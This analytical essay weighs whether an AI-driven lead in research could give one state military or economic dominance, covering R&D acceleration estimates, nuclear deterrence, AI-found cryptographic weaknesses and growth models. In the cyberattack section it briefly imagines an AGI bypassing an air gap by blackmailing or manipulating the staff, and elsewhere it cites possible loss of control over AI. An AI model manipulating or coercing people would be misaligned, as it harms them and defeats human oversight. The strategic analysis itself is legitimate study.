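The uncertainty is wider than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to measure and probably the easiest to improve on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust, though METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate and, according to Bot Mutiny, took no payment from the company.

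METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments as well. Once he accounts for that, AI's share falls below half. The dispute matters for estimates of how long a lead could last, because a rival can steal a model more easily than a data centre.

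If METR is right about the doubling, the leader in the example is 12 months of ordinary progress ahead after six months. That is far short of 60, and the gap is larger than it looks, because even doubling progress requires researchers to work much faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers to double its overall progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, along with more computing power for training, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two count about equally and experiments don't become more plentiful, the researchers must work four to nine times as fast. They have also used up the easier ideas sooner, which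 brings her estimate to about ten times. This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

By her figures, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the speed of progress. By the same method, making progress ten times as fast would require researchers to work more than a hundred times as fast, even if new ideas didn't get harder to find, unless they also got far more computing power. The five-year gap in the example requires a far greater acceleration than anyone has measured.

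Cotra does not find this reassuring. The researchers' speed-up has grown quickly, and better models could make it grow further. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders are therefore less able to check this part of the assessment than any other.

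### Computing power and judgement

Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how computing power limits the loop. In the formula, the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power raised to the power 0.45. If AI multiplies the labour by ten and the computing power stays the same, progress becomes only about three and a half times as fast. If both rise tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. The exact exponents are uncertain, but computing power would almost certainly still limit progress, because even a million brilliant researchers need it to test their ideas.

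Believers in an insurmountable lead reply that AI could remove the chip shortage by speeding up the design and production of chips, as Amadori and colleagues record. AI could certainly help with design, but production requires building factories and power stations, which Ord's estimates of generation time suggest would be the slowest part of the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions chip production and electricity supply among the things that could stall the trend, although the company considers a stall unlikely because no capability it measures has yet levelled off.

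The work that people still do could also slow the loop. In a standard test, Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster. In April 2026 its best model made the program 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the company still sees large weaknesses in how well its models judge which goals to pursue. Agents built on its models also did much better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

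Cunningham and colleagues consider a related possibility, that AI becomes very good at the narrow skills needed for AI research while its broader abilities improve more slowly. A state could then lead by years on benchmarks but by much less in anything that would help its economy or armed forces.

### Theft, copying and shared ideas

A trained model is a set of files, so a rival that stole them would get the product of the leader's research without repeating it. In an intelligence explosion, the stolen model would also be able to do AI research, so the theft could start the rival's own take-off as well as narrowing the gap once. How much the rival gains depends on its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, a state with equally good AI researchers but a tenth of the leader's computing power for experiments would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. It would probably be slower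 than that, because AI researchers also need chips to run on.

A rival can also train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives, a method called distillation. This requires only access to the product, but it copies the model's behaviour rather than the methods behind it, and it can't begin until the leader makes the model available. At the ordinary pace of research, a delay of three months hardly matters. If research were going ten times as fast, the leader would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in those three months, before rivals could start copying the model. A leader that wanted to stay ahead could stop selling its best models, but it would lose considerable revenue.

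Ideas also spread, through publications, conversations and people changing jobs. Cunningham and colleagues show how much ideas can matter. They report that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. But the leading companies keep much of what they learn private. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these companies rarely publish even the trend in their pretraining loss, a measure of how well their models can compress text after the first stage of training.

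A state can lose a lead based on ideas more easily than one based on factories. Anthropic clearly worries about this, and told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But if AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the results, and a careful company could probably keep them secret for longer.

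### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI have fallen sharply. In April 2024 Alibaba's chairman put Chinese firms at least two years behind. In June 2026 Bill Drexel (2026) wrote in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese laboratories tended to trail American ones "by just months", and at a fraction of the cost. These estimates are informed judgements rather than measurements, and they reveal little about the models that companies keep to themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's acceleration looks greater when its recent internal models are counted, so a comparison of released models may understate the American lead.

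Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, thinks the competition is too close for either country to break away. That doesn't do much to answer Aschenbrenner, who argued that a lead of months would be enough. A six-month lag can mean a small gap in capability or a huge one, depending on how fast the leader is moving. Drexel's evidence does show that China has repeatedly caught up with American models, so the methods behind them must have been within its reach, whether its engineers discovered, learned or copied them. For the United States to gain a runaway lead, China would have to lose its ability to obtain new methods in any of these ways.

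He adds that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will suddenly take off. That may have been true in June, but in November, according to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment led many people to expect faster progress.

China's limited computing power is the best reason to think that it might fail to keep up. In 2024, the Commission's staff cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind. A laboratory can make up for some of its shortage of computing power with clever methods, especially if it only has to match a model that already exists. It would have much more trouble if progress depended on running vast numbers of AI systems as researchers and testing all their ideas. Chinese models could therefore stay within months of American ones for years and then fall behind quickly.

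METR's figure doesn't show that this has begun. If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month lag equals a year of progress at the old pace, which is much less than Aschenbrenner's step from human-level to superhuman AI. METR also studied a single American company, so its assessment doesn't show whether Chinese laboratories have been speeding up too.

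## Whether superior AI could defeat a nuclear-armed state

Even if one state got years ahead of the rest in AI, it would still have to turn that lead into military power, and its most important rivals would have nuclear weapons.

In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in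 that time.

For that to happen, military technology would have to advance roughly seven to thirty times as fast as it does now, and factories would have to turn new designs into weapons at the same pace. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is far smaller. A bigger problem with the example is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition would have planned a very different war, or none, if Iraq had been able to destroy London or New York.

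Other writers take the possibility seriously but do not claim that victory is certain. In a 2025 paper that Fearon discusses in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the "sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons" first among five national security problems that AGI poses. Amadori and colleagues draw on that paper and on Aschenbrenner for examples: new weapons of mass destruction, defences against existing ones, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and vast coordinated swarms of drones. They also mention "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy. In a 2025 strategy paper that Amadori and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms. They did not recommend racing for that monopoly. According to Pruet and colleagues,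 they considered the prospect so threatening that it called for a new security regime.

### Why a few surviving warheads would be enough

Fearon replies that a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever the attacker's other strengths, such as better drones or an economy many times larger. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons can reach an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so a country can lose every battle and still do its enemy terrible harm.

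Fearon compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one. AGI might give a state new ways to hurt a rival's people from a distance, but the rival could answer threats against its vital interests with nuclear threats.

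Fearon's main example is North Korea. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, such a small country would be almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Despite its superiority, the United States has not been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons. The example is somewhat less clear-cut than he suggests, because the regime survived with Chinese support for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. Still, its nuclear weapons mean it no longer has to rely on a protector.

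Fearon's argument covers only countries with nuclear weapons, and only interests for which they would risk nuclear war. He accepts that the first state to use AGI well in battle might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Superior AI could therefore help decide a very important war without letting the winner dominate the loser.

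To do more than that, a state would need a disarming first strike, a near-perfect missile defence, or some combination of the two.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same time. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate mobile launchers and even today's quietest submarines. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles would kill fewer civilians, making a strike easier for political leaders to order.

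Three NATO countries and Russia depend heavily on submarines for deterrence, and Pruet and colleagues describe how AI might make submarines easier to detect. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and AI might discover ones that work at higher temperatures, which would make sensors based on them more practical at sea. No one had confirmed such a breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026. They imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have advanced by about a century, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

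However, a state that discovered a new way to find submarines would still have to manufacture the sensors, spread them across the oceans and keep them working, and a rival would have a good chance of noticing.

The attack would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per launcher, the risk that at least one survives is almost one in ten, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. Real failures would probably not be independent, since one fault in shared software or one effective decoy could save dozens of launchers at once, which would make the outcome even harder to predict.

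Fearon thinks an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance that a first strike would succeed. A government cannot rehearse a strike against a real enemy and learn from the faults, as it can with an air traffic system that runs every day. Simulations depend on many assumptions, and nobody would know whether the AI's simulations were better than human ones or badly misleading. A leader would have to risk the country on the AI's prediction that the plan would work.

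Edward Geist goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon reports, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no AGI could combine readings from many different instruments into one reliable picture (sensor fusion) well enough for a disarming strike. The defender can make sensor fusion as difficult as necessary by adding decoys. In a 2025 RAND working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon discuss the limits that physics and computational complexity (how much work a problem takes as it grows) place on any AGI.

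Results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases of a problem or exact answers to it, so a good approximation might be enough for an attacker. It would have to be very good, because the attacker must miss almost nothing. Missing information is a more basic limit, because no amount of computing can recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

The defender could also protect its weapons by keeping bombers in the air, burying warheads for later use, or putting weapons on the seabed. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal, the United States could use Lake Superior and China could use Qinghai Lake, all beyond the reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces. Most of these measures take time, so their success depends largely on whether the defender learns of the danger before the attacker is ready. Pruet and colleagues observe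 that armed forces have no experience of adapting to a century's worth of military science in a decade. The worry that the defender would adapt too slowly seems better founded than the idea that no countermeasure exists.

Fearon doubts that leaders would launch a premeditated strike just because their odds had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first.

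### Missile defence

A defence doesn't have to be perfect if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's weapons, and Pimpale points out that the ability to intercept retaliatory missiles also makes an imperfect strike more tolerable. If ten warheads survive and the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is about 35 percent. With a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, this rises to about 90 percent. A reckless government might accept the remaining risk, about one in ten, of losing at least one city. Fearon mostly considers the strike and the defence separately, so the arguments in his chapter are weaker against the two combined.

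Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. At that rate, three missiles would get through, which could destroy much of Israel if they carried nuclear warheads. He also expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which would strengthen the defense if the interceptors could find their targets.

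The attacker's missiles can be difficult to intercept. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles and fractional orbital bombardment, in which a weapon travels part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down. Both can change course, and the attacker can choose the changes at random, so the defender's AI has no pattern to discover. Cheap decoys multiply the number of objects to track. No one could test the whole defence at full scale, even though it would have thousands of components and would have to work the first time.

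A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon argues that if drug smugglers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, a government could probably smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them in cities. It could also release underwater drones from commercial ships near important ports. Ukraine has attacked Russian airfields with drones smuggled deep into Russia, although hiding a nuclear warhead for years would be much harder.

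Smuggling warheads abroad would be an alarming way to restore deterrence. A government that did so would risk losing control of them, and their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent. They would also deter the other side only if it believed they were there, and convincing it would prompt a search. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, is better evidence for Fearon's view. Russia appears to have developed it partly because of concern about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited such defences. Russia was responding to a possible defence long before that defence could have worked against a large attack.

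### Cyberattack on nuclear command

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking could shut down a less advanced military, perhaps even before the leading state had widely deployed its AI. To disarm a nuclear power this way, the attack would have to go undetected beforehand and block every route by which an order could reach a weapon.

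Fearon expects damage to a rival's nuclear command and communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact. Sabotage of the weapons themselves might last longer, but he thinks it would probably be temporary too.

Fearon's main remedy is the air gap, keeping a system physically separate from outside networks. Nuclear forces already use air gaps to a significant degree, but they can fail. The Stuxnet worm spread on removable drives and damaged Iranian centrifuges. Fearon also imagines an AGI getting around the gap by blackmailing or manipulating the people inside, and says he isn't sure what anyone could do about that. Some messages must travel by radio, and he would protect those with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

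Hacking creates doubts for the attacker as well. Leaders can't be sure whether an enemy has planted software in their own systems, or whether a failure is an accident or sabotage. Fearon thinks this could make both sides slightly more reluctant to start a war. Rendall and colleagues see the opposite danger in a confrontation that a state enters without knowing its rival has already compromised its forces, so that both sides expect to win. Fearon's more hopeful result requires leaders to doubt their own systems, which is hard to expect of them in a crisis.

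### Swarms of autonomous weapons

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them. A smaller swarm might threaten to kill every opposing leader and official. The attacker would have to build all these drones, give them enough power to travel long distances, keep them hidden and coordinate them. Even then, it is hard to see how they would reach a submarine in the middle of an ocean.

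Killing the leaders would not necessarily prevent retaliation. They could have given officers the authority to launch, or set up a system to retaliate automatically. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A swarm that threatened a government's leaders might therefore leave the government's nuclear weapons intact and make an accidental launch more likely.

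Fearon also doubts that an AI's ideas would quickly become an operational force. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and an armed force that has learned to use it. At each stage, people with different interests have to make thousands of small decisions. He suspects the greatest military gain would go to the country that used AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, and that doing so would depend more on its government and society than on its AI. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do most of this work and to build more robot factories. That would remove much of the human labour, but people would still disagree over what to build and who pays for it.

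Swarms could still be formidable against an army in the field or a country without nuclear weapons, but against a nuclear state they would have to succeed almost perfectly, like any other disarming strike.

### Weapons nobody has conceived

Much of Aschenbrenner's confidence comes from weapons that no one can yet describe. He expects entirely new scientific ideas and suggests that one could be a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Nobody can say how reliable such a device would be or how to defend against it, because no design exists.

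Fearon calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. In his imaginary example, someone proposes that AGI will build a perfect missile shield, and Fearon answers that the enemy could smuggle bombs in. The other person replies that AGI will also detect all smuggling, and Fearon can only say, "That would really be something." No policy could protect against an endless series of such capabilities.

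The limits Fearon sees on AGI go beyond the general's private coin tosses. For instance, an AGI could not reliably predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many hidden interactions. These limits help a defender hide and surprise an attacker, but they don't rule out most new weapons, and Fearon admits they aren't tight.

Some new weapons would be terrible but not decisive. Aschenbrenner mentions a disease that targets one ethnic group, which Fearon thinks would be hard to achieve because of human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system. Even if it worked, submarine crews at sea could retaliate. Fearon concedes that reliable mind control would defeat nuclear deterrence, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among people's most serious problems.

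Believers can reply that humans cannot judge what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, in a 2024 essay on controlling superintelligence, among the writers who think whoever reached it first might be able to take over the world. The reply has some force against Fearon, because a much more capable mind might find a way around his countermeasures that no person would foresee. That possibility should lower anyone's confidence that nuclear deterrence would survive.

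We don't know what a superintelligence could do, so we don't know how likely it is that a decisive weapon exists, or that a state with a short lead could find and build one in time. A government might still want to race as insurance, because it considers even a small chance of subjugation intolerable.

But if people can't tell what a superintelligence could do to an enemy, they also can't tell whether they could control it themselves. Fearon adds that if its powers really were godlike, no institution could be trusted with them, including one's own government, and the only rational policy would be to stop the work everywhere, by force if necessary. He presents this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong, not as a recommendation. Someone who accepts the premise could still prefer to be first if a rival was certain to build a superintelligence anyway. Without that assumption, the argument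 from ignorance supports restraint more than racing.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery offers a limited test of some of these ideas. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and did not publish their methods.

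The capability has strategic value. Pruet and colleagues had listed breakthroughs in codebreaking among the advances that could disturb deterrence, since an enemy that can read or forge messages can cause misunderstanding and escalation. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to move to newer encryption faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

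The discovery supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, because AI helped to find weaknesses that had always been in the mathematics and that the designers of widely used systems had missed. A state that had found them alone and kept quiet might have read its rivals' secrets for years. Governments have kept such knowledge to themselves before. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and concealed it until others had published the idea.

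This time, two companies made the discovery separately. As far as outsiders can tell, neither had the capability to itself long enough to gain a lasting advantage, though the companies are withholding the exact dates. Both are American and probably use similar methods, so the fact that they found the same weaknesses does not prove that a Chinese laboratory has found them too. But it suggests that a secret that can be discovered through mathematics is hard to monopolise once several laboratories have models good enough to find it.

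Defenders also had a replacement ready, and software is much easier to replace than a fleet of submarines. The post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to them in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The world was prepared for this threat partly by luck, because cryptographers had developed the standards out of fear of quantum computers.

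Switching to quantum-resistant encryption still takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own target dates from several years away to the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. New encryption can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected the attacks to improve (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

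The newer schemes may not all last either. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use, but defenders may have to change their encryption more often.

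The companies' statement does not specify whether the December weaknesses affect military communications. Those weaknesses would not help an attacker break the printed codes Fearon proposes if the codes are truly random and operators use each one only once. Such codes have no mathematical structure to exploit, so an attacker would have to steal them or corrupt the people who hold them.

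## Whether superior AI could bring lasting economic dominance

A state with superior AI might also dominate the others by outgrowing them economically. Tom Davidson gives the fullest argument for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Such a state would not need to attack anyone or break any international norm, so there would be no invasion for its rivals' nuclear weapons to deter. Davidson leaves aside whether those rivals would go to war rather than fall behind.

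### The growth argument

An ordinary economy cannot quickly turn its income into more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. Davidson expects this loop to make growth faster and faster, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio would be the same in a century if both grew at the same steady rate. In Davidson's model, an economy's growth rate rises with its size, so the larger one pulls away. If one economy starts at 60 units, initially growing at 6 percent, and another starts at 40, initially growing at 4 percent, they reach 150 and 67 after ten years, and 600 and 100 after fifteen. His formula is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant.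 The larger economy's output becomes infinite soon after year fifteen, which is impossible in a real economy, so the formula describes at most a period of acceleration.

A simpler example, with constant growth rates, shows how much the leader's gain depends on how long it grows faster than everyone else. Suppose a state with 25 percent of world output starts to grow at 30 percent a year while everyone else grows at 3 percent. Its share stops rising once the others also reach 30 percent. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Aschenbrenner suggested that growth of 30 percent or more was possible by the end of the decade.

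| Years before the others also grow at 30 percent | Leader's share of world output by then |
|---|---|
| Half a year | 27 percent |
| 1 | 30 percent |
| 3 | 40 percent |
| 5 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 77 percent |

A six-month lead could matter enormously in AI research, but it hardly matters for economic dominance. Even if the leader's economy doubled every year, roughly as fast as Davidson expects physical capital to grow soon after AGI, its share would reach only about 32 percent after six months. However, a lead in growth could last longer than a lead in AI, because a rival that built AGI half a year later might then need many more years to make enough chips and robots to use it widely.

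### Trade and copying

The other countries could also trade with one another. If the United States kept 25 percent of world output and tried to grow without them, they could form a bloc with the other 75 percent and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, and in the example above the leader takes almost five years to reach that share. He finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share that high, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. But Britain's rise took generations, and its share never came close to half. A bloc is more likely to outgrow the rest of the world, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

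No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised firms in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He still thinks a leading country might accept this, or separate its economy from the others gradually, because an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss. Voters might not be willing to wait for that recovery.

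He finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader. Followers can adopt in a few years what the leader spent decades inventing, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To stop them, the leading country's government would have to block spies and hackers. It would also have to forbid its companies to sell their best products abroad, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

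Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn a great deal by selling their systems to, say, German manufacturers, and the AI would teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. Davidson thinks a government could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort. He thinks that effort would most likely come from an alliance that extends today's export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind, or from a small faction that has seized power in a coup.

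A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, on the forum LessWrong, replies that leaks, spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace, so a country deep in an intelligence explosion might move too fast for them. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough and one of months might be, provided nobody attacked or blockaded the country. This argument works better against spying than against trade, because a company that sells a new robot abroad delivers it as fast as it can make it. Countries that are behind would also have their own AI to help them copy.

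Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries would then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources nobody yet owns, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90 percent of world output might be able to claim 90 percent of the solar system. He leaves open whether a country with a smaller share could take nearly everything by getting there first.

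### When a lead compounds

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tries to work out when an early lead in AI would last. He models three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one, in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI, but copying and saturated markets shrink the gaps.

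If hardware is plentiful and AI research does not accelerate itself, the lead grows when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two erosion rates. In one of Sytsma's examples, each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year without the feedbacks, and each feedback has a strength of 0.9. The feedback product of 0.81 exceeds the erosion product of 0.04, so the lead compounds. In another example, the erosion rates are both 0.25 and the feedback strengths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the two economies converge.

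When hardware is scarce, the leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on more hardware. A lasting economic lead therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, which makes the case for dominance broader than Aschenbrenner's. But such leads were rarely extreme without one. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years in 2,024 of Sytsma's simulations, and 96 percent of these included self-reinforcing AI research.

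In all, about four fifths of the simulations ended in divergence, but that share depends on Sytsma's assumptions and is not the probability that a lead would last. He drew the strength of AI's effect on its own improvement evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60 percent of his runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. He also assumed that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners keep control of it.

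### Weak links

Many economists doubt that growth would become nearly so fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links hold back the rest. They still estimate that about half of past growth came from automation, according to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so an economy gains each time it moves a task from people to machines.

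Suppose a product takes ten steps that need equal amounts of labour, and AI learns to do nine of them at almost no cost. If all the workers move to the tenth step, output can rise at most tenfold, and it then stalls until a machine can do that step too. A tenfold rise over twenty years would mean extraordinary growth of about 12 percent a year, but that growth would not continue. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate greatly only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, the steps that limit output.

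The resulting forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output might be 4 percent higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13 percent by that year, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent. If the leader in the earlier example grew at 13 percent for a decade and the others never sped up, it would finish with 46 percent of world output, still less than the half it would need.

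The weak-link argument is strongest if AI does some tasks very well and others badly. AGI, by definition, would do most or all cognitive tasks, so the remaining weak links would mostly be physical, such as building power stations and moving goods. Davidson assumes that robots will take over this work too. If robots arrive much later than AGI, the leader will grow more slowly than he expects, and its rivals will have more time to copy it.

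### Inventing and adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies have gained more from them than the countries that invented them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories, and it became the leading economic power. Ding attributes much of this to how many ordinary engineers a country trained. He and Allan Dafoe have made a similar argument about armed forces, which took decades to absorb electricity. Pruet and colleagues agree that broad technological advances and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons.

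On this view, the United States could win the race to AGI and still gain less from it than China. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat putting AI to work in the economy as a separate race, in which the United States is strong in software but behind in manufacturing. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and already has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and China's at about 10 percent. But he found that for many practical purposes, such as translation or routine programming, the two countries' best models already differed only marginally. He expects each country to lead in different parts of AI.

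Figures on who uses AI give Ding some support. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its models per person rises strongly with a country's income. Although Anthropic is an American company, Singapore used its models 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Canada 2.9 times. So access to the best models has spread quickly across borders, at least to rich countries that are friendly to the United States. Anthropic warns that the benefits may go mostly to rich countries and widen the gap with poorer ones. The data cannot show whether the United States or China is gaining more from AI, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and heavy use of a chatbot need not raise output.

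Such figures are also a poor guide to the effects of AI more capable than today's. Companies have to retrain people and reorganise their work around current systems, whereas AGI might do much of the reorganising itself. That would weaken the historical pattern Ding relies on, since a country could be short of engineers and still adopt AGI quickly. Slow growth today is also weak evidence against fast growth later. If Jones is right that the largest gains come only when the last weak links are removed, productivity growth could look ordinary until shortly before it surged.

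A state that wants its economy to grow faster than the rest of the world's needs AI to spread quickly at home and slowly abroad. These aims conflict, because a product that is cheap and easy for a company in Ohio to adopt is usually just as easy for one in Osaka or Shenzhen, unless the government blocks the sale.

### From AGI to power

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It describes five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over the AI, and political effects that follow from the other four. Loss of control could badly damage the state that built the AGI, and so could political unrest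 if AI put millions of people out of work.

CNAS adds that AGI will make a state richer or more influential only if it can perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A system that can do an accountant's job adds nothing to the economy if the computing power costs more than the accountant. This obstacle would probably shrink as computing became cheaper, but a short lead could end before that happened. CNAS also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the second country could still catch up.

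Countries without nuclear weapons or advanced AI would have the most to fear from a much richer leading state. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers the possibility that they would permanently lose the ability to compete in global markets and politics, though it also gives reasons to think events would be less simple. The leading state could pressure such a country without military force by threatening to cut off the AI its hospitals and banks ran on.

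Nuclear-armed states are much harder to coerce. Sytsma says that the economic advantage he models is not the power to compel anyone. Great wealth could pay for more sensors and interceptors, but not for the near-certainty of success that a disarming strike would need. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that before nuclear weapons, a country's ability to resist invasion depended heavily on the size of its economy, because the economy paid for its army. He argues that this no longer holds for a country with even a modest nuclear force that can survive attack, such as North Korea's.

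## How the belief changes the choice between speed and safety

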